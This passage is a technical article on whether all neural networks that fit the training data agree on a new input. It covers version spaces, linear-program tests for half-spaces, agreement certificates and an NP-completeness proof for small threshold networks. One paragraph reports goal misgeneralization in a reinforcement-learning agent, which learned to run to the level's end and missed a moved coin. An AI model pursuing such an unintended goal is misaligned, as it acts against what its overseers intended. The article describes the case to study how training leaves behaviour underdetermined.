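# Deciding whether any neural network that fits the training data would disagree on a new input

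## The question and the terms needed to state it

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a training procedure receives examples, each an input paired with a correct answer (its label), and adjusts a model until it reproduces those answers. People then use the model on new inputs. A finite set of examples rarely settles the answer on every new input, because many models can fit the same examples and still differ elsewhere. The problem is to decide, given the examples, a kind of model and one new input, whether two models of that kind can both fit the examples but give different answers on that input. A computer can decide this quickly for linear models. For neural networks, the problem is hard when the network is small and trivial when the network is large and unrestricted.

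A small case has the same structure. An engineer tests four identical brackets. The ones carrying 10 and 20 kilograms hold, and the ones carrying 50 and 60 break. She wants a rule of the form "a bracket breaks at c kilograms or more". Setting c to 30 or 40 fits all four tests, but at 35 kilograms a cutoff of 30 predicts a break and a cutoff of 40 does not. Every cutoff that fits the tests is above 20 and at most 50, so they all predict a break at 70 kilograms.

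A *consistent model* is a model that gives every training example its label or, where the targets are numbers, a value within a stated tolerance of the target. The *version space* is the set of all consistent models of a given class, which for the brackets means every cutoff above 20 and up to 50. The *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two models in the version space give different answers: all loads strictly between 20 and 50. The *disagreement question* asks whether one particular input lies in that region. Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014), in *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, put the two sets into symbols, for a class F and a set S of examples (x, y):

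- V = {h in F : h(x) = y for every (x, y) in S}
- DIS(V) = {x : h(x) ≠ g(x) for some h and g in V}

The idea of a version space comes from a learning procedure that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 1977 and described again in a 1982 article. The procedure orders models from specific to general and stores only the most specific and the most general models consistent with the training data. *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) brought the idea to neural networks and defined the disagreement region, under the name "region of uncertainty". It also cites David Haussler's 1987 observation that both sets of stored models can grow exponentially with the number of examples. They can therefore be too large to store, which is a good reason to ask about one input at a time.

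The size of the region depends on the model class and on which examples happen to be in the training data. Hanneke (2014), in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, gives the example of models that label a point in the plane "+" inside some upright rectangle and "−" outside it. If the data contain a few "+" points with "−" points scattered around them, the models that fit disagree only in a frame-shaped zone between the two groups. If every example is "−", they disagree at every unseen point, because a rectangle shrunk to that point fits all the labels, and so does a rectangle somewhere else. Each further "−" label then removes only one point from the region.

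### Who needs the answer

Labels often cost money, and a learner that can answer the disagreement question need not buy the ones it can deduce. The engineer has no reason to test a bracket at 70 kilograms, but a test at 35 would halve the range of possible cutoffs. In the procedure of Cohn and colleagues, as Wiener and colleagues write it out, the learner takes unlabelled inputs one at a time. If an input lies in the current disagreement region, the learner requests its label and discards every model that contradicts it. Otherwise, it moves on to the next input. Cohn and colleagues compare this kind of halving with random sampling for finding a boundary on a line to within a small error ε. The number of examples needed grows roughly like 1/ε with random sampling, but only like the logarithm of 1/ε with halving.

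Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* to learn a robot's reward function, which may be a neural network, from people's preferences between pairs of motions. They ask people only about pairs that two remaining candidate reward functions rank differently. They also prove that, in the basic version of the method, a single mistaken preference permanently removes the person's true reward function from the candidates. So a "no" to the disagreement question means that all consistent models agree. Concluding that their shared answer is right also requires assuming that the labels are correct and that the true function belongs to the class.

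A classifier can also use the answer to decide when to abstain. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, study learners that must either predict accurately or output "I don't know", which they may do only a limited number of times. In their example, an agent walks through a network of paths. Each stretch of path has a known list of three numbers, and its cost is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. After one walk, the agent has seen that a stretch with [1, 1, 1] costs 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] costs 1. A stretch with [0, 1, 1] must then cost 2 whatever the weights are, because its list is the difference of the other two. A stretch with [0, 0, 1] could cost anything. An agent that fits the weights [1, 1, 1] to its data predicts a cost of 1 for that stretch, when the true cost is 0, and it never switches from a route costing 13 to one costing 12.

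When the class is finite, Li and colleagues can answer the disagreement question by listing what every remaining model outputs on the input. If the outputs all agree, the learner gives that answer. If they differ, the learner abstains, receives the true label and removes at least one model, so it abstains at most N − 1 times for a class of N models. If no models remain, the true function was never in the class. This method doesn't work for a network with real-valued weights, because there are infinitely many weight settings to list.

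The question also bears on whether training has fixed what a system will pursue. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned a video game, CoinRun, by trial and error. During training, the coin it was meant to collect was always at the end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran competently to the end and missed it. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" earn the same reward in training but differ on a level where the coin has moved. The agent learned from rewards rather than labelled examples, so this is only a loose match to the question, but here too the training left open what the agent would do on a new input. The agent missed the coin less often when the experimenters placed it at random in more of the training levels.

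### Two forms of the question

In the *data-only form*, we are given only the class, the examples and the input x. In the *trained-network form*, we also have a trained network f0 that is consistent with the examples, and we ask whether any other consistent network in the class disagrees with f0 on x.

The two forms always have the same answer. If consistent models g and h differ on x, then f0(x) cannot equal both outputs, so at least one of the two contradicts f0. With two possible labels, the trained-network form takes one search for a model that fits the examples and gives x the label opposite to f0(x). The data-only form takes one search per label, a reduction that the treatment of linear classifiers takes up. Having f0 also shows that some network of the given size fits the data. Without f0, determining this can itself be hard when the size is small, and the data-only form inherits that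 difficulty. A proof that the data-only form is hard therefore leaves open whether the problem stays hard when f0 is given.

The output of f0 alone measures how uncertain one network is and misses the differences among all consistent networks. Cohn and colleagues tried this approach with networks whose output lies between 0 and 1, treating outputs from 0.1 to 0.9 as uncertain. Ordinary training also tends to draw sharp boundaries through regions with no examples. In one task, the positive points formed two separate triangles, and the initial random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds, the method had placed its queries around the sampled triangle and still had not detected the other.

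### Networks as classes of models

A feed-forward network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a number z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and applies a fixed function to z. A *threshold* unit outputs 1 if z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. A *ReLU* unit outputs max(0, z). In a ReLU network, all the hidden units, those between input and output, are ReLU units. Cohn and colleagues used the sigmoid, a smoothed threshold function.

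Training changes a network's weights but not its architecture. An architecture defines a class of models, which contains every function the architecture computes under some setting of the weights. Different settings can compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Disagreement therefore means a difference in outputs, and two networks with very different weights may agree on every input.

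Suppose a ReLU network has one input, one hidden unit and a constant added at the output, and must output exactly 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1 to fit the training data. Both max(0, x) and 1 − max(0, 1 − x) fit the data. At x = 2 they output 2 and 1, so x = 2 lies in the disagreement region.

Now suppose we care only whether the output on a new input reaches 1/2. At x = 2 the two networks agree, and so does every other consistent network of this size. A network with a single ReLU unit cannot rise in one place and fall in another. It has to rise between the two examples, so its output at x = 2 is at least 1. With a second hidden unit, consistent networks can disagree. For example, max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1) fits both examples but outputs −1 at x = 2.

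### What would prove a "yes", and what would prove a "no"

That last network is a *witness*, meaning a consistent network that gives the other answer on the input x. A witness makes "yes" easy to check, by running the network on each training example and on x and comparing the results. (In the data-only form, the proof is a pair of networks.) The argument about rising and falling is an *agreement certificate*, a checkable proof that all consistent models give the same answer on x. A "no" is a claim about every consistent network, including those that no training run has ever produced, so a thousand trained networks that agree on x do not amount to a certificate.

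Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems partly by whether their answers have short proofs. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those for which every "no" answer has one. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and whether one exists is the open question of P versus NP.

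If the disagreement question is NP-complete for some class of networks, then some "no" answers have no short agreement certificate unless NP equals coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. Particular inputs may still have one, as x = 2 did above, because NP-completeness concerns only the worst case.

Even the "yes" side has a catch. A witness is a list of real numbers, and nothing guarantees that suitable weights have a short written form. The class ∃R, the existential theory of the reals, exists for problems of this kind. It contains the problems that reduce to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The one-unit network shows how the translation goes. Let w, b, a and c be the unknown weights and constants, and for each input x introduce an unknown t with

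t ≥ 0, t ≥ wx + b, t·(t − wx − b) = 0.

These conditions force t to equal max(0, wx + b). We also require a·t + c = y for every training example and a·t + c < 1/2 at the new input. Any real-valued solution is a witness, meaning a network that fits the training data and disagrees on the new input. The system is not linear, because it contains products of unknowns such as a·t.

*The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (Schaefer, Cardinal and Miltzow, 2024) shows that such solutions can be hard to write down. The equations x₀ = 2 and xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁², for i from 1 to n, are short, but in their only solution xₙ has about 2ⁿ binary digits. Other systems have only irrational solutions. ∃R contains NP, and every problem in ∃R can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. ∃R and NP could turn out to be equal, though researchers usually think this unlikely, and nobody has found natural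 short proofs of "yes" for the hardest problems in ∃R. If the question for a class of networks is as hard as those problems, a witness can exist without anyone knowing a short way to write it down.

### Outer and inner bounds

When the disagreement region is too hard to compute, a learner can bound it with simpler regions. Cohn and colleagues proposed using a superset or a subset of it. A superset is an *outer bound*, and all consistent models agree on any input outside it. A subset is an *inner bound*, and at least two consistent models disagree on any input inside it.

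Suppose the engineer has established only that every consistent cutoff lies between 10 and 60. This gives her an outer bound, the loads from 10 to 60, which proves that all consistent rules agree at 70. It doesn't settle whether they agree at 55, although they all in fact predict a break there. The rules with cutoffs 30 and 40 give her an inner bound, the loads from 30 up to 40, which proves that consistent rules disagree at 35. It doesn't settle whether they disagree at 45, although the rules with cutoffs 30 and 50 do.

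The same terms apply to the range of outputs on a single input. In the one-unit example, the argument about rising and falling gives an outer bound of "1 or more" for the output at x = 2. This whole range lies above 1/2, so the bound proves agreement on whether the output reaches 1/2. The two networks written out above output 1 and 2, so both values belong to the true range. Outputs that networks actually reach can prove disagreement if two of them fall on opposite sides of the cut, but they cannot prove agreement, however many fall on the same side.

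Neither bound is guaranteed to be close. Cohn and colleagues observe that a simple box works well as an outer bound for rectangles in the plane, but that in 20 dimensions such a box might have to include most of the input space. They found that as classes become more complex, the inner bound tends to become very small, while the outer bound tends to grow until it covers effectively the whole input space and can't prove agreement anywhere. Their neural-network method, the SG-network, produces an inner bound by training two consistent networks to differ as much as possible.

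## Linear classifiers: two linear programs decide the question

A linear classifier, also called a half-space, is a single threshold unit that outputs −1 instead of 0. It outputs +1 when w·x + b ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise, where w is the list of weights, b is the constant and w·x is the weighted sum of the inputs. When each input consists of two numbers, the boundary is a straight line in the plane, and one side is labeled +1. For this class, a computer can answer the disagreement question exactly, so outer and inner bounds are unnecessary.

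### Reducing disagreement to fitting

Adding a new input x to a training set S with the label +1 gives one data set, and adding it with the label −1 gives another. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) prove in Lemma 39 of *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* that x lies in the disagreement region exactly when some model in the class fits the first data set and some model in the class fits the second. The lemma holds for any class of models with two labels, including neural networks.

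- Suppose one model fits S with (x, +1) and another fits S with (x, −1). Both fit S, so both belong to the version space. They give x different labels, so x is in the disagreement region.
- Suppose x is in the disagreement region. Then two models in the version space give x different labels. With only two labels available, one model outputs +1 and so fits S with (x, +1), and the other outputs −1 and fits S with (x, −1).

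The printed lemma reads as if both fits had to fail before the models agree, but the proof shows that one failure is enough.

The *consistency problem* is to decide whether any model in a class fits a given labelled data set. The lemma reduces deciding whether consistent models disagree on x to two consistency problems, one for each label of x. If both have a solution, some consistent models disagree on x. If only one does, every consistent model gives x that label. If neither does, no model in the class fits S. With more than two labels, we solve one consistency problem per label and check whether at least two have a solution.

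El-Yaniv and Wiener use the lemma to build a classifier, the *consistent selective strategy*, that, like the learner of Li and colleagues, answers only where all consistent models agree. The "lazy" version attempts the two fits for each input as it arrives, without computing the disagreement region. If the labels are correct and the true function belongs to the class, its answers are never wrong. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no other strategy with this guarantee can answer on more inputs. If a strategy outputs +1 on an input where two consistent models differ, the model that outputs −1 there could be the true function, so the strategy could be wrong. Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, uses the same two fits to decide whether a learner should request a label.

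### The linear programs

A linear program asks for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities and, optionally, make some linear expression as large or as small as possible. Suppose there are n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), each input has d numbers, and s is the label we want to try on x. The unknowns are the d weights in w and the constant b:

- yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training example i
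- s(w·x + b) ≥ 1

We solve this once with s = +1 and once with s = −1. The inputs are known numbers, so we never multiply two unknowns together. Such products made the equations for a ReLU network non-linear.

The 1 on the right-hand side does not rule out any labeling that a half-space can produce. If a half-space fits the data, we can raise b slightly so that no positive example lies exactly on the boundary. Multiplying w and b by a large enough number then makes every total at least 1 in absolute value without changing any label.

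Khachiyan's ellipsoid method solves any linear program in a number of steps polynomial in the numbers of constraints, unknowns and digits in the data, as Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a *strongly polynomial* algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on the number of digits. Gil Kalai (2026) discusses it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. To test only whether a half-space can separate two sets of points, El-Yaniv and Wiener cite a method that takes on the order of n·r³ steps, where r is at most the smaller of n and d + 1. With n = 10,000 examples and d = 100 features, that is roughly ten billion steps for each label we try, which a laptop can do in seconds or minutes.

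If the targets are numerical and a consistent model must come within ε of each one, the constraints become −ε ≤ w·xᵢ + b − yᵢ ≤ ε. One linear program finds the smallest possible value of w·x + b and another finds the largest. Together they give the exact range of outputs that consistent linear models can produce on x.

### A worked example

Let the positive examples be (0, 2) and (2, 2), let the negative examples be (0, 0) and (2, 0), and let (u, v) be a general input. The table shows the result of trying both labels on each of three new inputs.

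| Input | A consistent half-space that outputs +1 | A consistent half-space that outputs −1 | Distance from the line v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | v ≥ 0.5 | v ≥ 1.5 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | v ≥ 1 | 4v − 3u ≥ 1 | 2 |
| (1, 3) | v ≥ 1 | none | 2 |

The entries are easy to check. For instance, 4v − 3u equals 8 and 2 on the positive examples, 0 and −6 on the negative ones, and 0 at (4, 3). The rule 4v − 3u ≥ 1 therefore fits all the data and rejects (4, 3).

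The line v = 1 is the *maximum-margin* boundary, the separating line whose nearest training example is as far away as possible. People often treat distance from this line as a measure of confidence. The inputs (1, 3) and (4, 3) are both at distance 2, but the data determine the label of only the first. A consistent boundary can tilt enough to pass above (4, 3), because the examples constrain it only between u = 0 and u = 2. At v = 3, all consistent half-spaces output +1 when u is between −1 and 3, and they disagree outside that range. At v = 4, the range widens to between −2 and 4.

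A linear classifier that can abstain usually does so on inputs close to the boundary. El-Yaniv and Wiener report a better trade-off between how often the classifier answered and how often it erred when it abstained only on inputs where consistent half-spaces disagree.

### Why a "no" always has a short proof

The proof of "none" in the table uses a property of half-spaces. If a half-space gives several points the same label, it also gives that label to every weighted average of them, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The set of all such averages is the *convex hull* of the points.

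The point (1, 2) is halfway between the two positive examples, so every consistent half-space labels it +1. The point (1, 0) is halfway between the two negative examples, so every consistent half-space labels it −1. Since (1, 2) lies two-thirds of the way from (1, 0) to (1, 3), a consistent half-space that labelled (1, 3) as −1 would also have to label (1, 2) as −1, so none can. The point (1, 2) is therefore in both the convex hull of the positives and the convex hull of the negatives with (1, 3) added, and the weights that place it in both hulls form an agreement certificate.

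Such a certificate always exists when the answer is "no". This follows from Farkas' lemma, a form of linear-programming duality, which says that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a false statement. In the example, we multiply the inequalities for (0, 2) and (2, 2) by 1/2 each, those for (0, 0) and (2, 0) by 1/6 each, and the one for (1, 3), with s = −1, by 2/3. The unknowns cancel on the left and the right-hand sides add up to 2, which gives 0 ≥ 2.

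The b terms cancel only if the multipliers on the positive points have the same total as those on the negative points, and the w terms cancel only if the two weighted averages are the same point. So whenever the linear program has no solution, the multipliers give a point that lies in both convex hulls.

The certificate is also small. The multipliers have to satisfy d + 2 linear equations: d for the weights, one for b and one to fix the total. If these equations have a non-negative solution, they have one with at most d + 2 non-zero entries. In the plane, four points are enough. We can drop (2, 0) from the example and use the point (2/3, 2), which lies on the segment between the positives and on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 3). A certificate for a million training examples with 100 features needs at most 102 non-zero multipliers. The multipliers also need only polynomially many digits.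 Anyone can check the certificate by multiplying and adding, without trusting the solver.

### Testing one input and writing down the whole region

In the small example, we can describe the whole region on which consistent half-spaces agree on +1 with three inequalities: v ≥ 2, u ≤ v and u + v ≥ 2. With more dimensions, such a list can become enormous. Lemma 25 of El-Yaniv and Wiener limits the number of half-spaces needed to describe the region to

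2(d + 1) · (2en/d)^⌊(d+1)/2⌋,

where e ≈ 2.718. This bound grows exponentially with d, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that any data set comes close to it.

The growth can happen, as the following data set shows. Each input has 21 numbers, and the origin is the only negative example. Each of the 40 positive examples has 1 as its last number, +1 or −1 in one of the other 20 places, and 0 elsewhere. By the convex-hull argument, all consistent half-spaces output +1 on x exactly when the last number of x is at least 1 and at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other 20. Writing the second condition as linear inequalities takes one for every choice of 20 signs, or 1,048,576 in total, but testing a single input takes only two linear programs with 22 unknowns and 42 constraints each. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning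 algorithm*, also avoid maintaining the region explicitly, which they call computationally cumbersome.

Other questions about the version space are hard even for half-spaces. Each training example restricts (w, b) by a linear inequality, so the consistent weights form a convex set. Knowing what share of that set gives x the label +1 would be useful, but Gonen, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz (2012) note in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces* that computing the volume of a convex body exactly is intractable, so they use randomised approximations. They also point out that deciding whether the version space contains any allowed setting is NP-hard if the weights are restricted to a fixed grid. The linear programs are fast partly because the weights can be any real numbers.

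### How many inputs the data settle

An exact test is of limited use if it finds disagreement almost everywhere, as it does for some data. In Theorem 14, El-Yaniv and Wiener place all inputs on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other, with one class on each arc. The tangent line at any point outside the training set separates the training examples of the two arcs. Shifting this line slightly one way or the other changes the label of that point but not of any training example. Consistent half-spaces therefore disagree on every new point, however large the training set is, and the region of agreement has probability zero.

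The arcs are a worst case. For inputs drawn from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, Corollary 33 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of inputs on which consistent half-spaces disagree is at most on the order of

(log n)^(d²) / (n · δ^((d+3)/2)).

The proof works because only examples at the corners of each class's convex hull can affect the version space, and Gaussian data have few corners. The share falls almost as fast as 1/n when d is small, but the exponent d² makes the guarantee useless for larger inputs. With d = 10, and ignoring the constants, (log n)^100 / n doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about 10^281. El-Yaniv and Wiener call the result a strong indication that the approach could be useful in practice. That seems fair for a handful of features, but with hundreds of features the formula gives no useful guarantee, and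 only running the test on real inputs would show how often it finds agreement.

### Mislabelled examples

One wrong label can break the method. Suppose someone adds (1, 3) to the worked example with the label −1. No half-space fits all five examples, so the version space is empty and both linear programs fail for every new input, including (1, 1). Anyone who counts "not both fits succeeded" as agreement will wrongly conclude that the data determine the label of every new input.

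A learner that chooses which labels to request may never detect the problem. Hsu points out that it requests a label only when either answer could be fitted along with the data it already has, so some model still fits everything it has collected, whichever label comes back. It can finish with a model that fits its own data perfectly but is much worse than the best model in the class.

The natural fix is to allow up to k errors. Trying every choice of examples to misclassify is infeasible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick 10 examples out of 1,000, and nobody knows a fast method for the general case. *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds* (2017) credits Johnson and Preparata (1978) with the proof that finding the half-space with the fewest errors is NP-hard. Later work showed that even if some half-space labels 99.9% of the examples correctly, it is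 NP-hard to find one that labels 51% correctly. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces is Hard* (2010) extends this to the case where a much simpler rule, an AND of a few yes-or-no features, fits the data almost perfectly.

The hardness carries over to the disagreement question by a short argument. Give every training input an extra number equal to 0, and let the new input be 0 everywhere except for a 1 in the extra place. The weight on the extra number affects only the new input, so any half-space with at most k errors can give it either label. Two such half-spaces therefore disagree on the new input exactly when at least one exists, and a fast answer to the disagreement question would tell us whether k errors are achievable. (The argument covers only the data-only form.)

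Well-behaved inputs, such as Gaussian ones, make the problem only partly easier. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves hardness results for Gaussian inputs and boundaries through the origin, assuming that Learning With Errors, a standard cryptographic problem, is hard. For learners that need only come within α of the best error rate on Gaussian inputs, *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) describes a known method as essentially optimal, with lower bounds that grow like d raised to a power on the order of 1/α². At α = 0.1, that power is on the order of 100.

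The problem becomes easy again if we stop counting errors and add up penalties that grow smoothly with the size of the mistake. The *hinge loss* of an example is max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)). It is 0 for an example on the right side with room to spare and at least 1 for a misclassified one. Call a half-space consistent if its total hinge loss is at most τ. We add an unknown tᵢ for each example and require

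- tᵢ ≥ 0 and tᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) for every i
- t₁ + … + tₙ ≤ τ.

These constraints are all linear, so two linear programs again find the smallest and largest values of w·x + b. Consistent half-spaces disagree on x if the smallest value is below 0 and the largest is at least 0. The same method works for any convex loss, though the programs may no longer be linear.

Limiting the total hinge loss instead of the number of errors changes the question. Every misclassified example adds at least 1 to the hinge loss, so a half-space with total hinge loss at most k makes at most k errors. The converse fails because a single mislabelled example far from the boundary can push the total above k. The hinge-loss version space is therefore a subset of the half-spaces with at most k errors, and we can use it to prove disagreement among them but not agreement. For noisy data, Dasgupta and colleagues instead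 compare the errors of two models fitted with opposite labels on x.

### The last layer of a deep network

Most neural networks that classify inputs end in a linear classifier. The earlier layers turn the input x into a list of numbers φ(x), its *features*, and the last layer computes w·φ(x) + b. If we freeze the earlier layers, only w and b can vary, so we can solve the two linear programs on the features of the training examples and the new input. With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and constant. The requirement that the correct class score at least 1 more than every other is still linear, and we solve one program per class.

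If both programs succeed, each solution gives a setting of the last layer that fits the training data, and the two settings give x different labels. Putting either setting back after the frozen layers produces a network of the original architecture, so the pair proves "yes" for the whole class of networks. However, if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, the feature lists of the examples and of x, each with a 1 appended, can be linearly independent. In that case, for any labels we choose, some setting of the last layer produces them, so the test finds disagreement on x whatever the training labels were.

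If only one program succeeds, all consistent networks with *these* earlier layers agree on x, but networks with different earlier layers may not. For example, suppose a ReLU network with one input and two hidden units labels an input +1 when its output is at least 1/2 and −1 otherwise. The training data are x = 0 with label −1 and x = 1 with label +1, and training has produced the hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, x + 1). The features of the inputs 0, 1 and 2 are then (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 3). The middle pair is the average of the other two, so any last layer that labels both x = 0 and x = 2 as −1 must also label x = 1 as −1, which contradicts the data. The frozen-feature test therefore returns an agreement certificate for the label +1 at x = 2. But the earlier witness, max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 1), has the same architecture, fits both examples and labels x = 2 as −1. This is possible because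 its second hidden unit bends at x = 1, where neither frozen unit does.

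## Small threshold networks: a proof that the question is NP-complete

Two linear programs answer the disagreement question for a single threshold unit, but the question is NP-complete for a network with two threshold units in a hidden layer and a third that combines their outputs. The proof starts from the theorem in Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* (1989) that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network can fit a given training set. Stephen Judd had proved a similar result in 1987, but his hard cases were irregularly wired networks whose number of hidden units grew with the number of inputs, whereas Blum and Rivest's network always has two.

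### Two half-spaces instead of one

Suppose for now that the output unit computes AND, so the network outputs + exactly when both hidden units do. Each hidden unit outputs + on a half-space. The network fits the data if every positive example lies in both half-spaces and every negative example lies outside at least one of them.

The difficulty is that each negative example must be rejected by at least one half-space, but we don't know which. If we did, the constraints would separate into two lists of linear inequalities, one per half-space, and a linear program could solve each list. With 100 negative examples, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments of examples to half-spaces, or about 10³⁰.

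The same observation shows that the problem is in NP. Once we fix the assignment, the weights only have to satisfy linear inequalities whose coefficients come from the training data. If such a system has a solution, it has one with polynomially many digits. *NP-Completeness of the Three-Dimensional Polyhedral Separation Problem* (Guo, 2026) uses this argument for a problem in bone surgery. The surgeon wants at most k flat cuts that keep every tumour point inside the removed piece and every healthy point out of its interior, which amounts to fitting an AND of k half-spaces to labelled points.

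Trying all the assignments is slow, but a faster method might exist. Blum and Rivest encode a problem already known to be NP-complete as a training set, to show that a polynomial-time method would let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

### From colourings to networks and back

The problem is *set splitting*. We have elements numbered 1 to n and a list of sets of these elements. We want to colour each element red or blue so that no listed set is all one colour. With the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, we can colour element 2 red and the others blue. If we add {1, 3}, no colouring works, because two of the three elements must share a colour and every pair is on the list.

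László Lovász proved set splitting NP-complete, and *Half-space separation in monophonic convexity* (2024) credits him with the version in which every set has exactly three elements. The original paper's proof of the theorem starts from set splitting, but some later accounts get this wrong. For example, *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar, 2026) names three-dimensional matching instead.

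We can assume that every listed set has at least two elements, since nothing can split a set of one. Blum and Rivest turn the list into a training set whose inputs are strings of n zeros and ones:

- The origin, which is all zeros, has the label +.
- For each element i, the point eᵢ, with a 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere, has the label −.
- For each listed set, the point with a 1 in the place of each of its elements has the label +.

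An AND of two half-spaces fits these examples exactly when the sets can be split.

*A colouring gives a network.* One half-space has weight −1 on every red element, weight n on every blue element and constant 1/2. It accepts the origin, which scores 1/2, and rejects eᵢ when i is red, because the score is −1/2. A listed set has at most n − 1 red elements and at least one blue one, so its point scores at least n − (n − 1) + 1/2 = 3/2 and is accepted. The other half-space is the same with the colours exchanged, so it rejects eᵢ when i is blue. Both half-spaces accept every positive example, and each eᵢ is rejected by one of them.

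*A network gives a colouring.* Suppose two half-spaces fit the examples. At least one of them rejects each eᵢ. Colour i red if the first half-space rejects it and blue otherwise. Now suppose some listed set, with m elements, came out all red. Let w and b be the weights and constant of the first half-space. It rejects eᵢ for every element i of the set, so wᵢ + b < 0 for each of them, and adding these m inequalities gives

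Σwᵢ + m·b < 0.

The half-space accepts the origin, so b ≥ 0. Then Σwᵢ + b is at most Σwᵢ + m·b, so it is also negative. But Σwᵢ + b is the half-space's score on this set's point, a positive example, so the network doesn't fit the data. The same argument rules out an all-blue set.

A fast method for fitting two half-spaces would therefore give a fast method for set splitting, so fitting them is NP-complete. The proof also works for k half-spaces and k colours. When k = 3 and each set has two elements, the proof encodes the problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

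### Disagreement with a trained network in hand

Blum and Rivest's theorem does not yet cover the trained-network form of the disagreement question, where we already have a consistent network f0.

Yato and Seta (2003), in *Complexity and Completeness of Finding Another Solution and Its Application to Puzzles*, study this kind of situation under the name "another solution problem". A known solution sometimes makes the next one easy to find. *The Complexity of Computing Second Solutions*, by Egidy, Glaßer and Godau, gives the example of a round trip that visits every point of a network once, which can be reversed to get a second. In other cases a known solution doesn't help. Every number is divisible by 1 and itself, but finding another divisor can be hard. Egidy, Glaßer and Godau prove that, in general, the difficulty of finding a first solution gives no information about the difficulty of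 finding a second. We therefore need a separate proof that the problem is hard when f0 is already known.

Blum and Rivest's construction supplies one if we take the origin out of the training set and make it the new input. The rule "the coordinates sum to at least 1.5" fits the remaining examples, since it rejects every eᵢ, whose sum is 1, and accepts the point of every listed set, whose sum is at least 2. Using this half-space for both hidden units gives a network f0 that fits all the data. It labels the origin −, because the sum there is 0.

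A consistent network that disagrees with f0 on the origin must label it +. Such a network would fit Blum and Rivest's whole training set, including the origin, and one exists exactly when the sets can be split. A fast algorithm for deciding whether any consistent network disagrees with f0 on the origin would therefore decide set splitting. This decision problem is also in NP, by the assignment argument, so it is NP-complete. The data-only form is NP-complete on the same examples, because f0 always exists and the two forms always have the same answer.

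In this construction, f0 looks the same for every list of sets, so it carries no information about whether they can be split.

Testing a single input is easy with one half-space, even when the whole region is too large to write down, but with two half-spaces it is hard in the worst case.

### The three-element example

Take the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The training examples are the five labelled rows of the table, and the new input is the origin. Element 2 gets one colour and elements 1 and 3 the other, which leads to these two half-spaces:

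- A accepts when −x₁ + x₂ − x₃ + 1/2 ≥ 0.
- B accepts when x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 1/2 ≥ 0.

(The general recipe would use the weight 3 in place of +1, but +1 is enough when every set is a pair.)

| Input | Training label | Score in A | Score in B | A and B | f0: sum ≥ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | − | −0.5 | 1.5 | − | − |
| (0, 1, 0) | − | 1.5 | −0.5 | − | − |
| (0, 0, 1) | − | −0.5 | 1.5 | − | − |
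| (1, 1, 0) | + | 0.5 | 0.5 | + | + |
| (0, 1, 1) | + | 0.5 | 0.5 | + | + |
| (0, 0, 0) | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | + | − |

Both networks fit the five examples and they differ on the origin, so A and B together form a witness.

Adding the set {1, 3} puts (1, 0, 1) into the training set with the label +. The witness no longer fits the data, because A scores −1.5 at that point. No other witness exists. One half-space must reject two of the three unit points, say e₁ and e₂, so w₁ + b < 0 and w₂ + b < 0. That half-space also accepts (1, 1, 0), so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ 0. Subtracting this inequality from the sum of the first two gives b < 0, so the half-space rejects the origin. The same argument works for the other two pairs, so every consistent network labels the origin −.

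This argument is an agreement certificate, and it is short because there are only three pairs to consider. With more elements, a certificate may need a separate contradiction for each of a huge number of ways to share out the negative examples between the half-spaces. With a single half-space there is nothing to share out, so one list of multipliers is always enough. No single half-space that fits the data accepts the origin here, even with only the sets {1, 2} and {2, 3}. The midpoint of e₁ and e₂ is also the midpoint of the origin and (1, 1, 0), so a half-space that accepted the origin and (1, 1, 0) would have to accept e₁ or e₂. All consistent half-spaces therefore agree on the origin, but with one more hidden unit the answer depends on a colouring problem.

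### When the output unit is not an AND

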